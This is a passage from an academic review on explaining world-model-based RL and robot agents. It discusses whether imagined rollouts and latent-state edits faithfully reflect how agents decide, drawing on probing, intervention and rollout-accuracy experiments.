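A rollout can correctly predict what an agent will do next without showing that the agent relied on it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) demonstrate why with an experiment in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves in some ways as if it plans, for instance by performing better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA is an ordinary policy without planning. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict its next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

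The network predicted MuZero's behavior correctly 40 percent of the time from the current state and action alone, and 87 percent of the time when it also received the most visited rollout from MuZero's search. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, while the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. Plans are thus much easier to read than activations, which is a good reason to show a planner's rollouts to users. But the network still erred 13 percent of the time, and a rollout may not match what the agent does, since some plans change when the agent searches again.

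Chung and colleagues then let DRC and IMPALA each act for five steps inside a learned world model. They had trained this model alongside the agents, but neither agent used it to choose actions. With these simulated rollouts, the network predicted the two agents' behavior better than it had predicted the planners' behavior from their plans, because the world model was nearly perfect and each agent behaved in it almost exactly as it did in the real game.

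The best predictions in the experiment therefore came from rollouts that the agents had never consulted. Accurate predictions may be enough for a user who only wants to know where a robot will go. They are not enough to explain why it goes there, because a rollout that matches the agent's later behaviour can be either a plan the agent used or a forecast made from outside.

Chung and colleagues also tested poor world models by making the model much smaller, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent's position inaccurately. Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less for the planners' own plans than for the simulations. They suggest that an agent placed in a badly predicted scene becomes confused and behaves unlike itself, whereas a plan remains informative even if it is based on a mistaken view of the future. A plan that contains an error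 still led to the action, so it explains the action better than a simulation does, even when the simulation is the more accurate forecast. However, the evidence comes from one puzzle game, and the results with poor models were mixed when the task was to predict whether the agent would step on a marked tile.

### Do robots need to imagine before they act?

Yuan and colleagues built all three designs of world action model on the same pretrained video generator and trained them as similarly as possible. One of the three, their own Fast-WAM, learns to predict video but skips this step when the robot acts. They also built a fourth version, which has the same structure as Fast-WAM but was not trained to predict video. They tested all four on two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin and LIBERO. RoboTwin has about 50 two-armed tasks, and they ran 100 trials per task in clean scenes and another 100 in randomised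 ones. On LIBERO, they ran 2,000 trials across 40 tasks.

| Version | Imagines when acting? | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Imagining the future at test time made hardly any difference on average, while learning to predict video during training added 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. The effect of video training was larger on a real robot that folded towels. Without it, the robot succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts, while the versions with video training did far better and had fairly similar success rates. The video-first version had the highest success rate, but took 810 milliseconds to compute its actions, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM.

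The averages don't show how much the results vary between tasks. In clean scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90 percent of trials, compared with 52 percent for the joint version and 50 percent for the video-first one. When the task was to move the stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM succeeded in 77 percent of trials, compared with 85 and 89 percent for the other two. It is hard to say how much of the variation comes from imagination and how much from chance differences between training runs.

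Yuan and colleagues trained each version separately, so they found that a robot can learn to act without imagination, but not that the joint version ignores the video it generates. The conclusion is much firmer for Fast-WAM itself, which does not consult imagined video when it decides. Its design prevents the part that produces actions from accessing future video during training, and no future video exists when the robot acts. If a researcher had the same network generate a video of a robot arm reaching for a cup, that video would have played no part in the decision to reach.

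Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, tested the joint design more directly. In 500 trials with a real robot, they compared a joint model with a version whose action stream could not access the imagined future, and also disturbed parts of that future. Without access, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was still searching for or approaching an object. Disturbing the later imagined frames mattered most in those stages, while disturbing the nearest frames mattered most during grasping and placing. A joint model can therefore depend on its imagined future, and how much it does so seems to vary within a single task. These experiments are interventions, the kind of evidence that a test of faithfulness needs.

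### Why accurate imagination and success go together

*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like strong evidence that robots rely on what they imagine. Its joint world action model predicts video together with each short sequence of actions. The researchers adapted the model to RoboTwin with 50 demonstrations per task in clean scenes, then compared its predicted frames with those the camera recorded after the robot carried out the actions. They tested it in clean scenes and in randomised scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

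In randomised scenes, the robot succeeded in 85 percent of the episodes with the most accurate imagination and in 27 percent of those with the least accurate. The link between accuracy and success was much weaker in clean scenes, where success stayed between 86 and 96 percent for all but the 6 percent of episodes with the largest errors. Failure could itself make a scene hard to predict, for example when the robot knocks something over, so Sidorov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the first 100 steps of each randomised episode. The robot still succeeded twice as often when its early imagination was accurate as when it was poor.

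But a third factor, such as an unfamiliar scene, could make both the video and the actions worse without either affecting the other. Suppose a robot never uses its imagined video. In 100 familiar scenes, it succeeds 90 percent of the time and its video is accurate 90 percent of the time. In 100 unfamiliar scenes, those figures are 20 and 10 percent. Within each group, success is unrelated to the video's accuracy.

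- *Accurate videos* come from 90 familiar scenes with 81 successes and 10 unfamiliar scenes with 2, so the success rate is 83 percent.
- *Inaccurate videos* come from 10 familiar scenes with 9 successes and 90 unfamiliar scenes with 18, so the success rate is 27 percent.

These invented numbers come very close to the real ones, even though they describe a robot that doesn't rely on its imagined rollouts at all. Looking only at the first 100 steps wouldn't help, because the scene is unfamiliar from the start. Difficult tasks could have the same effect, since the comparison pools episodes from 50 different tasks. To show that the robot relies on its imagined rollouts, a researcher would have to keep the scene the same, change only the rollouts, and see whether the robot's actions change.

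Sidorov and colleagues also reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in each setting. In 19 of the 20 failures in clean scenes, the robot had imagined the outcome correctly, including the mistake. For example, when it stacked blocks in the wrong order, its video showed the wrong order. A planner that scored this outcome properly would have looked for a better one, but the joint model generates the video and actions together and has no step at which it compares the imagined result with the instruction. The video is therefore useful as a warning of what the robot is about to do, but it doesn't show an outcome that the robot evaluated and preferred. In 13 of the 20 failures in randomised scenes, the robot misjudged the scene itself, for example by grasping the wrong object and imagining that it would do so.

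Another of their experiments changed only the training. Success in randomised scenes rose by 8 percentage points when they kept some separate practice in video prediction while adapting the model to RoboTwin. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that learning to predict video helps whether or not the robot predicts video when it acts. It remains open whether imagining at test time helps in unfamiliar scenes. Fast-WAM scored highly in randomised scenes after training on 25,000 demonstrations in them. On a leaderboard that allows only clean demonstrations, Sidorov and colleagues list it at 77.8 percent in clean scenes and 1.9 percent in randomised ones.

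### Can intended outcomes be recovered after training?

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that if an agent doesn't record any future when it acts, it is impossible in general to work out afterwards what it was aiming for. They consider agents that learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the return the agent expects if it takes that action and acts well from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. They ask which future states the agent expected when it arrived at that value.

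Yau and colleagues base their argument on a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to state A and another to state B. In both states, the better action earns 2 points and the worse one earns 1, so both opening actions have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell whether the agent expects to pass through A or B. They conclude that when an environment has more than one optimal policy, no explanation produced after training can recover the intended outcome.

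The example supports only the weaker claim that a value alone does not determine a future. This is true even without ties, since an expected return of 2 could be a certain 2 points or a one-in-five chance of 10. Having more than one optimal policy doesn't always make the future ambiguous, because a machine with two buttons that open the same door has two optimal policies but only one future. The example also assumes that the researcher knows only the value of the starting state. With the full table of Q-values and a model of the environment, the researcher could follow the agent's choice and see that, if it takes the action that leads to A, it will next take the action worth 2.

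Their remedy is to keep a record during training. Next to each Q-value, the agent stores a belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which lists how often it expects to visit each combination of state and action, with later visits counting less. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map by the same rule:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

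Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ marks the current visit, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing gives the Q-value. In the example, without discounting, the map for the move to A contains one visit to the start, worth 0, and one visit to A with the better action, worth 2. The total is 2, and the map shows that it came from A.

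Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values agree at every stage of training if both start at zero and the agent stores them in tables. The proof does not cover neural networks, which start from random values, but Yau and colleagues report that the method also works well with neural networks in practice.

The case for recording the agent's beliefs is strongest when some of them are false. In one experiment, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. A simulation of the real game would show the true risk and leave the agent's caution unexplained.

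How much of this applies to an agent with a world model depends on where the agent's preference comes from. A planner's rollouts already contain the outcomes it expected within its horizon, so a researcher only needs to save them. The argument applies fully to the terminal value, though, because many different futures could produce the 6 points at the end of the empty corridor. The same is true of the values DreamerV3's critic assigns. A researcher can use DreamerV3's world model to simulate what would follow, which isn't possible in Yau and colleagues' example, but the simulation shows only what the finished model predicts. If the critic still reflects errors that the world model made earlier in training but no longer makes, the simulation won't show them. In principle, a researcher could train a belief map alongside the critic, but would have to do so before anyone asks for an explanation.

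## Does an edit to the latent state produce the intended counterfactual?

Saved rollouts and belief maps can show only what an agent expected in the situation it faced. To create a different situation, such as the same road without the lorry, a researcher has to edit the latent state. The explanation then depends on whether the edit produced the intended change and nothing else.

### Why an edit can miss

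Suppose a latent state represents a car by its speed $v$ and its braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. In suitable units the state is $(v, v^2)$, so a car at speed 3 has the state (3, 9). A linear probe that returns the first number reads the speed perfectly. To ask what would happen at speed 1, a researcher moves the state along the probe's direction until the probe reads 1. This gives (1, 9) instead of the correct state, (1, 1), because the edit leaves the braking distance unchanged.

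The edit has failed, even though the probe now gives the right reading. Both numbers carry information about speed, and the edit changed only one of them. If the dynamics model relies on the other, the imagined car will move as if its speed were still 3. The combination (1, 9) also never occurred in training, because a car's speed determines its braking distance, so training did not establish what the model should predict from it. The model might predict a slow car, a fast car or something unrelated to either, or its predictions might drift back towards states seen in training.

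This problem can occur even when a probe scores well. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares networks whose latent states form a flat sheet as a property varies with networks whose latent states form a curved surface, like $(v, v^2)$. A linear probe can read the property well from both, but they differ when a linear function predicts the latent state from the property. In the car example, that function gets the first number exactly right and the second one wrong. A researcher who plans to edit along a probe's direction should run this reverse check too, because moving in a straight line can take the latent state off a curved surface.

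### Information can be readable without being used

A probe only finds information, so researchers usually add an intervention to test whether that information causally affects the output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls this an important validity check. Experiments on two other kinds of network show that probing and intervention can give very different results.

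*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. Such a network keeps a vector for each patch of the image and collects information for its answer in a separate summary vector. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count with more than 90 percent accuracy from the vectors of patches containing objects, but swapping in different vectors for those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their vectors changed the answer.

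The summary vector showed a similar mismatch. A probe could read the count from it with about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the vector changed the answer only in the final layers, possibly because the network was still writing new information from the patches into it, which would overwrite an early edit. A researcher who edited wherever the probe scored best could easily have chosen a place where the edit had no effect.

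*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read information about the solution from the networks' internal states. Removing the directions those probes had learned changed behaviour only a little, about as much as removing random directions. Replacing the full internal state had a much larger effect.

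### What a shift in an Atari world model shows

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) combined probes with edits in two world models, IRIS and the diffusion model DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. Zhang recorded the internal values at each layer for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions of the ball and paddles from the console's memory. Zhang then trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict those positions from the internal values.

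The table gives the linear probe results for Breakout, using each model's best layer. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
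| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are weak evidence of what the models learned, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are stronger evidence, because the same probe fails completely on the pixels. In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted the hidden state in layer 5 during Breakout:

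$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ scales the shift. Zhang then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the next tokens with and without the shift. The correlation between $|\alpha|$ and this divergence was 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

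The correlation measures only whether larger shifts change the predictions more. It does not measure whether the imagined ball moved to the position the edit specified. It doesn't even measure whether the ball moved in the right direction, because $|\alpha|$ does not include the sign of the shift.

Almost any direction that affects the predictions should also give a high correlation. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. If shifts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produced divergences of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, the correlation would be 0.96. A shift of the same size in a random direction would have shown whether the probe's directions are special, but Zhang does not report one.

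The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, and Zhang infers from this that the model relies more on the paddle. By comparison, replacing the single token that covers the score and part of the bricks produced a divergence of more than 1. So the ball's position can be read from IRIS, but there is only weak evidence that this edit moves the ball.

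### One patch and twelve steps

Liu and Chen set a much stricter test with their two colliding discs. An edit had to produce the future the researcher asked for, the model had to continue that future by itself, and other edits of the same size had to fail. They could check this because a deterministic simulator computed the correct counterfactual. Their recurrent world model saw the discs for five frames, received no observations for two, and saw them once more at the moment of the edit. The edit changed one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction.

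Before any shortcut was tested, the models were checked to see whether they could predict the counterfactual when they received the altered observation in the normal way. If a model couldn't do this, an edit might fail because of the model, even if the edit itself was sound. The three models used for the final test succeeded in at least 92 percent of trials in each check.

To find the few directions that their patches use, they took the differences between edited and unedited latent states for 1,024 training examples, stacked them as rows of a matrix $D$ and applied a singular value decomposition:

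$$D = L\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The first column of $V$ is the direction that captures the most of the differences' total squared length. Each later column captures the most of what remains while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. If every difference were a multiple of (3, 4), one direction would capture them all. The first $r$ columns form the matrix $U$ in the patch $z^* = z + Uc$, and $r$ is the rank of the edit.

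After a single patch, the model ran for 12 steps on its own. A trial succeeded only if it met five conditions. The edited velocity had to be close to the requested value, and quantities that depend on it, such as the discs' relative velocity, had to be close to their corresponding values. Everything the edit should have left alone had to remain nearly unchanged at the moment of the edit. Over the 12 steps, the paths had to stay close to the simulator's, and the motion had to be roughly consistent with the simulator's physics. A model passed if at least 80 percent of its trials succeeded, the median errors were within limits and the controls behaved as required. It had to meet these criteria separately for trials without any collision and for trials where the discs collided and the edit altered what followed.

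Liu and Chen chose the rank on three development models from a list fixed in advance: 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32. Ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest to pass both kinds of trial on at least two models. They then froze the procedure and trained three fresh models, with these results:

| Fresh model | Successful trials without collisions | Successful trials with collisions | Passed both? |
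|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Yes |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | No |

Two of the three passes met the target Liu and Chen had set in advance. They warn against matching the four directions to the four velocity components of two discs. Rotating the directions within the space they span would allow exactly the same edits, so no single direction has a fixed physical meaning. They also point out that four is only the smallest rank on their list that passed, not the number of dimensions the model uses to represent the discs.

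The same four directions also worked for changes they were not fitted to. When Liu and Chen tried to change both velocity components of a disc, the patch succeeded in 90 percent of trials in the median model, compared with 97 percent when the model received the altered observation.

### What the controls rule out

A patch can bring a rollout closer to the intended future by accident, or a test can be so lenient that any rollout passes. Liu and Chen therefore ran several alternatives to the intended patch on the fresh models and specified beforehand how each should behave.

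| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Whether the procedure changes anything when nobody requests a change | Behaved as required |
| Random patch of equal size | Whether any disturbance of that size would do | Reached the target in none of the three models |
| Wrong object | Whether the effect is specific to the chosen disc | Behaved as required |
| Wrong time | Whether the effect depends on patching at the right moment | Behaved as required |

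Zhang's experiment lacks a random-patch comparison, which would rule out the possibility that any sufficiently large change to the latent state leads the model to the intended future.

The controls are especially important because the tolerances are fairly wide. Liu and Chen measure errors relative to the typical spread of each quantity, and they accept an error in the edited velocity of up to 0.39 of that spread in trials without collisions and 0.47 in trials with them. The two smaller edits are only about 0.17 and 0.34 of the spread, so a rollout that did not reflect them could still pass the velocity check. A success rate of 87 percent should therefore be compared with the controls' success rate rather than with zero.

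Liu and Chen's tests of position edits did not distinguish the intended edit from the alternatives. They moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 along one axis and left all velocities unchanged. The intended patch passed the basic test at every distance in all three development models, but leaving the latent state unpatched and applying a random patch of equal size also passed in all three. None of the models met the requirement that a patch for the wrong disc should do worse.

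This is probably because the shifts were too small for the test. Even the largest is only about a third of the typical spread in position, which is less than the tolerance for the edited velocity. Liu and Chen don't conclude that the model lacks information about position or that position can't be edited. But without the controls, they could have reported three successes out of three for an edit with no demonstrated effect.

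One caveat to the velocity results is that half of the trajectories in each training batch were counterfactual ones in which a disc's velocity had changed in just this way, so the model had been trained on situations like the edited ones. An agent that learns from its own experience doesn't get these counterfactual examples. If it has always braked behind lorries, its training data don't show what happens when it doesn't brake. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) states the general proposition that learning to predict what usually happens does not determine what would happen under a different action, unless the training data include interventions or the researcher makes further assumptions.

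Liu and Chen also trained models on factual trajectories alone. When both velocity components in an observation were changed, the median model still succeeded in 88 percent of trials, compared with 96 percent for models whose training included single-component edits. In this simple world, models could therefore usually handle the change without counterfactual training. Liu and Chen did not test the four-direction patch on these models, so it is unknown whether such a compact edit depends on counterfactual training.

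### Where the edit goes after it enters

The patch changes the latent state along four directions, but its effect may later move into other directions. For example, pushing a pendulum at its lowest point changes only its velocity. A quarter of a swing later, the velocity is back to zero and the whole effect appears in the pendulum's position. None of the effect remains in the original direction, but a single direction can still describe it.

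Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, found much the same in the model with the discs. They subtracted the latent state of the unedited rollout from that of the patched one after each step, and called the difference $\delta_k$ after $k$ steps. The share of its squared length that remains in the original four-dimensional space is

$$\frac{\lVert U U^{\top}\delta_k\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta_k\rVert^2}.$$

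Across three models, the median share was between 0.8 and 13.7 percent after a single step. To find out where the rest had gone, Chen and Liu computed how each step of the unedited rollout would change a small disturbance. This gives a matrix $J_k$ for each step, the Jacobian, and multiplying the matrices carries the original directions forward:

$$U_k = J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\, U$$

The space spanned by these moved directions contained 86.9 to 97.4 percent of the difference after one step and 87.8 to 98.3 percent after twelve. The edit therefore stays within a small subspace, but its direction keeps changing in a way that depends on the situation.

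They also checked that the moved part still has the edit's effect. At later points in the unedited rollout, they added the difference that the matrices predicted and let the model continue. Across nine models, this recovered between 74 and 103 percent of the improvement from the original patch. A value above 100 means that the restarted rollout came closer to the counterfactual than the patched one did. The effect also appeared in an LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network, although there the edit needed six directions and Chen and Liu computed it from the correct counterfactual latent state.

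Checking whether the edited values have kept their new settings is therefore a poor way to tell if an edit has lasted. After one step, a researcher who looked only at the original four directions would conclude that most of the edit had vanished, even though the model was still carrying it forward.

Linear estimates of an edit's effect can also be inaccurate. Chen and Liu used the model's sensitivities at the unedited state to estimate how the full patch would change the next eight predicted steps. The median error ranged from 19 to 116 percent of the size of the actual change, depending on the model and the kind of trial. A researcher who wants to know what a sizeable edit does therefore has to run the rollout.

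### From predictions to decisions

All these experiments measure how an edit changes a model's predictions. Liu and Chen's setting has no planner or policy, and every action is zero, so there is no decision for the edit to change. Even a perfect result there couldn't establish that an agent acts for the reason shown in the pictures.

The two can differ, as in the example of the car with the state $(v, v^2)$. Suppose the dynamics model uses the first number as the car's speed, while the policy brakes whenever the second number, the braking distance, is above 5. At speed 3, the braking distance is 9, so the car brakes.

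- *The pictures change but the decision doesn't.* The researcher edits the state from (3, 9) to (1, 9). The rollout shows a slow car, but the policy still brakes because 9 is above 5. The user concludes that speed doesn't matter to the agent. With the correct state, (1, 1), the car would not have braked.
- *The decision changes for a reason the pictures don't show.* The researcher removes a lorry from the latent state and accidentally lowers the braking distance from 9 to 4. The car stops braking and the pictures show an empty road, so the user blames the lorry. The policy never took the lorry into account.

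A dynamics model and a policy can depend on different parts of the latent state because they have different tasks. Kim makes the related point that a latent state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that matter for reward or for choosing actions.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives an example from agents that do plan. It compares variants of LeWorldModel on PushT, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes read the true state almost equally well from four of the variants, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, but the agents' success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. The probes missed something about the latent states that made a large difference to planning.

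To test how an edit affects a decision, a researcher has to run the agent's own planner or policy on the edited state and apply the same controls to the action it chooses. If a random edit of equal size also makes the car stop braking, the change in action is not evidence that the car was braking for the lorry.

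## Does the imagined future follow the real dynamics, and must it?

Even when an edit changes exactly what the researcher intended, the model may predict the wrong consequences. Whether this makes the explanation less useful depends on what the user wants to know.

Suppose the cart at the fork takes the detour. The researcher shows the user a rollout of the other route, in which the cart stops at a closed door and never reaches the goal. The user could see these same pictures in four different situations:

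| | The door is really closed (accurate) | The door is really open (inaccurate) |
|---|---|---|
| A planner compared this rollout with the detour (faithful) | The cart avoids a blocked route. | The cart avoids a clear route because its model wrongly predicts a closed door. |
| A fixed policy takes the detour at every fork (unfaithful) | The route is blocked, but the cart would have taken the detour anyway. | The route is clear, and the predicted closed door had no influence on the cart. |

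Anyone can check the pictures' accuracy by walking over to the door, but a researcher can check their faithfulness only by knowing what the cart computed.

The planner's model might predict that an open door will swing shut before the cart arrives, when someone has actually wedged it open. The planner then picks the detour. If the researcher corrected the rollout, the user would see the cart pass through the door and reach the goal sooner, and the detour would make no sense to the user.

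Accuracy matters when the user wants to know what would have happened. If the cart delivers a parcel late and its owner asks whether the door route would have been faster, the answer depends on the door, not on the planner's prediction about it. Accuracy also matters when forecasting the agent's behaviour over many steps, because the agent will respond to what it actually encounters. With an agent like DreamerV3, which acts without consulting rollouts, the pictures that follow an edited decision are only a forecast, so they are of little use if wrong.

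### Agents can succeed with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, introduce a measure of accuracy called latent rollout consistency (LRC). They record an episode in the real environment, then give the model the start of the episode and the recorded actions, and let it predict $H$ steps without further observations. The encoder separately infers a latent state from the real observations up to the same step. LRC compares the two:

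$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

Here $z_H$ is the latent state inferred from the real trajectory and $\hat z_H$ is the predicted one. A perfect score is 100 percent. Suppose the latent state is a single number that equals 1, 2 and 3 in three episodes, and the model predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so the LRC is 1 − 0.5/2, or 75 percent.

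They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pole upright. In CartPole, it has to do this by moving a cart underneath the pole. In Reacher, it has to move the tip of a jointed arm to a target. They trained some models on camera images and others on the simulator's state, which includes positions and velocities. The table shows results for CartPole.

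| Model | LRC from state, 10 steps | LRC from state, 30 steps | Reward from state | LRC from images, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 29.6% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 96.7% |

With images, TD-MPC2's rollouts missed most of the variation between episodes after ten steps, a fraction of a second of simulated time. The agent can still do the task well. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) reports CartPole rewards of 894 out of 1,000 for TD-MPC2 and 899 for DreamerV3 when both learn from images. LeWorldModel had much better rollouts from images but earned only 151 in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test.

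The gap was even larger when they gave TD-MPC2 a single image and the true velocities. Its LRC fell from 79.5 percent after ten steps to 5.0 percent after thirty, but it still earned a reward of 865. They suggest that training for reward allows task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the dynamics model. LeWorldModel learns without rewards and has no policy or value networks, so its planner depends entirely on the rollouts.

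TD-MPC2 may also not need the thirtieth step. Its planner looks only a few steps ahead and replans from a new observation after each action. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets the horizon to three steps in its baseline version of this agent. If a researcher displayed a thirty-step rollout of such an agent, the planner would never have computed the last 27 steps, which are also likely to be the least accurate.

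DreamerV3's scores may overstate the accuracy of the rollouts a user would see. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 random rollouts from each starting point and compared the average with the real trajectory. A user usually sees only one rollout, which on average lies further from the real trajectory than the mean of many.

Some of the errors arise because a model has to infer speed from several images. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new versions that also received the true velocities with each observation, TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 percent, though DreamerV3 did not improve. Prediction errors were also larger when the cart or pole moved fast. This matters for explanations because users may ask questions that depend on speed, such as whether a car would have stopped in time.

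A model that assigned almost the same latent state to every situation could score well because its states would be easy to predict, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also check whether they can decode positions and velocities from the latent state. A low score doesn't always mean that the dynamics model is bad, either. When they gave a planner the true simulator as its model and added noise only to the encoder, LRC fell sharply, but the reward could remain high.

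They chose deterministic tasks with few variables and describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that an agent needs an accurate model to succeed. They do not claim that all world models fail in the same way. Their test episodes used random actions to cover a wide range of states, so the scores may understate how accurate a model is along the paths a skilled agent usually takes. But a user's foil often leaves those paths too.

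Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use "faithful" differently from Jacovi and Goldberg. They call a world model faithful if its latent state preserves the full state of the environment and its predictions match what the encoder would infer after the real step. Faithfulness in this sense is a strict form of accuracy, because it compares the model with the environment.

An accurate model doesn't guarantee a successful agent. Schmidt and colleagues trained their model, world2vec, without rewards and to predict 10 to 40 steps ahead instead of one. Its LRC after one second was 96 to 98 percent, averaged over the same three tasks, compared with 52 percent for DreamerV3 and 16 percent for TD-MPC2. On CartPole, however, a planner that used world2vec scored at most 232. A researcher could use such a model as a separate simulator to estimate what would have happened, and use the agent's own model to explain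 the agent's choice. Where the two models disagree, the agent may have acted on a false prediction.

### Edited states are a harder test

Francisco and colleagues compared rollouts from edited latent states with a simulator. They trained 35 versions of TD-MPC2 on Pendulum, in seven settings with five models each. They then changed part of the latent state and measured how well the model predicted the effect of the change:

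$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta\hat y - \Delta y\rVert}{\lVert \Delta y\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the change the edit causes in the simulator, and $\Delta\hat y$ is the change the model predicts. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.) A model that ignored the edit would have an error of 1. If an edit moves the pendulum by 10 degrees in the simulator and the model predicts 25, the error is 1.5.

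The average error rose from between 0.84 and 1.05 after five steps, depending on the setting, to between 1.29 and 1.61 after ten and between 1.73 and 2.27 after 25. From ten steps onwards, predicting no effect would have been more accurate in every setting. The same models did much better without edits. After ten steps, their ordinary rollouts were closer to reality than those of a method that looks up the most similar recorded situation, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the seven settings.

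The test was demanding because the pendulum moved faster than in the models' training data. Francisco and colleagues used a linear map to translate latent states into observations, and acknowledge that the models may represent the relevant dynamics in a way this map misses. Liu and Chen's edits to the colliding discs succeeded far more often, but their models received positions and velocities directly and had trained on similar changes.

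In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific diagnosis of errors in long rollouts, arguing that world models tend to continue the motion already under way instead of following the forces that cause it. If so, a rollout might show a car still sliding after the researcher has removed the ice from the road.

### Rollouts drift towards familiar states

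Prediction errors would be less of a problem if researchers could tell when a rollout had become unreliable. A common method is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to distrust predictions on which they disagree. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this method on the kind of world model that Dreamer uses. They trained five networks for each agent, on four simulated tasks, and picked starting states where the networks agreed most and least. From each state, they ran 50-step rollouts with the agent's policy and simulated the same actions in the real environment. To measure the error, they used an extra decoder to turn the latent states into body positions.

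When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues' plots suggest that the rollouts moved towards regions of the latent space that the training data covered well, so the networks agreed about the next step even though the rollout no longer matched the environment. By contrast, a model that worked directly with physical states became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, which made its errors easier to notice.

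Berger and colleagues call this pull towards familiar regions an attractor behaviour. They treat the pattern as an observation and not a definitive finding, because the plots compress the latent space to two dimensions and show only the best training run for each task. The evidence that disagreement falls while errors grow is stronger, since it comes from measurements across all four tasks and five training runs per task.

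Disagreement can fall while the error grows. Suppose one number in a latent state measures how icy the road is. It is 0 for a dry road, which the model has mostly seen, and the researcher sets it to 10. In reality the ice would stay, but the model multiplies the number by 0.7 at every step. After five steps the number is 1.7 and the error is 8.3, and after ten they are 0.3 and 9.7. If the networks disagree less when the number is closer to 0, their disagreement shrinks at every step.

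Researchers often edit states to make them unusual, so a feature they add may fade during the rollout and leave an ordinary-looking future. This is an inference, not yet an experimental result. Berger and colleagues took their unfamiliar states from the agent's own rollouts and did not edit them, while Francisco and colleagues did not check whether the effects of their edits faded. In Chen and Liu's results with the discs, the effect of an edit was still there after twelve steps, so fading is not inevitable.

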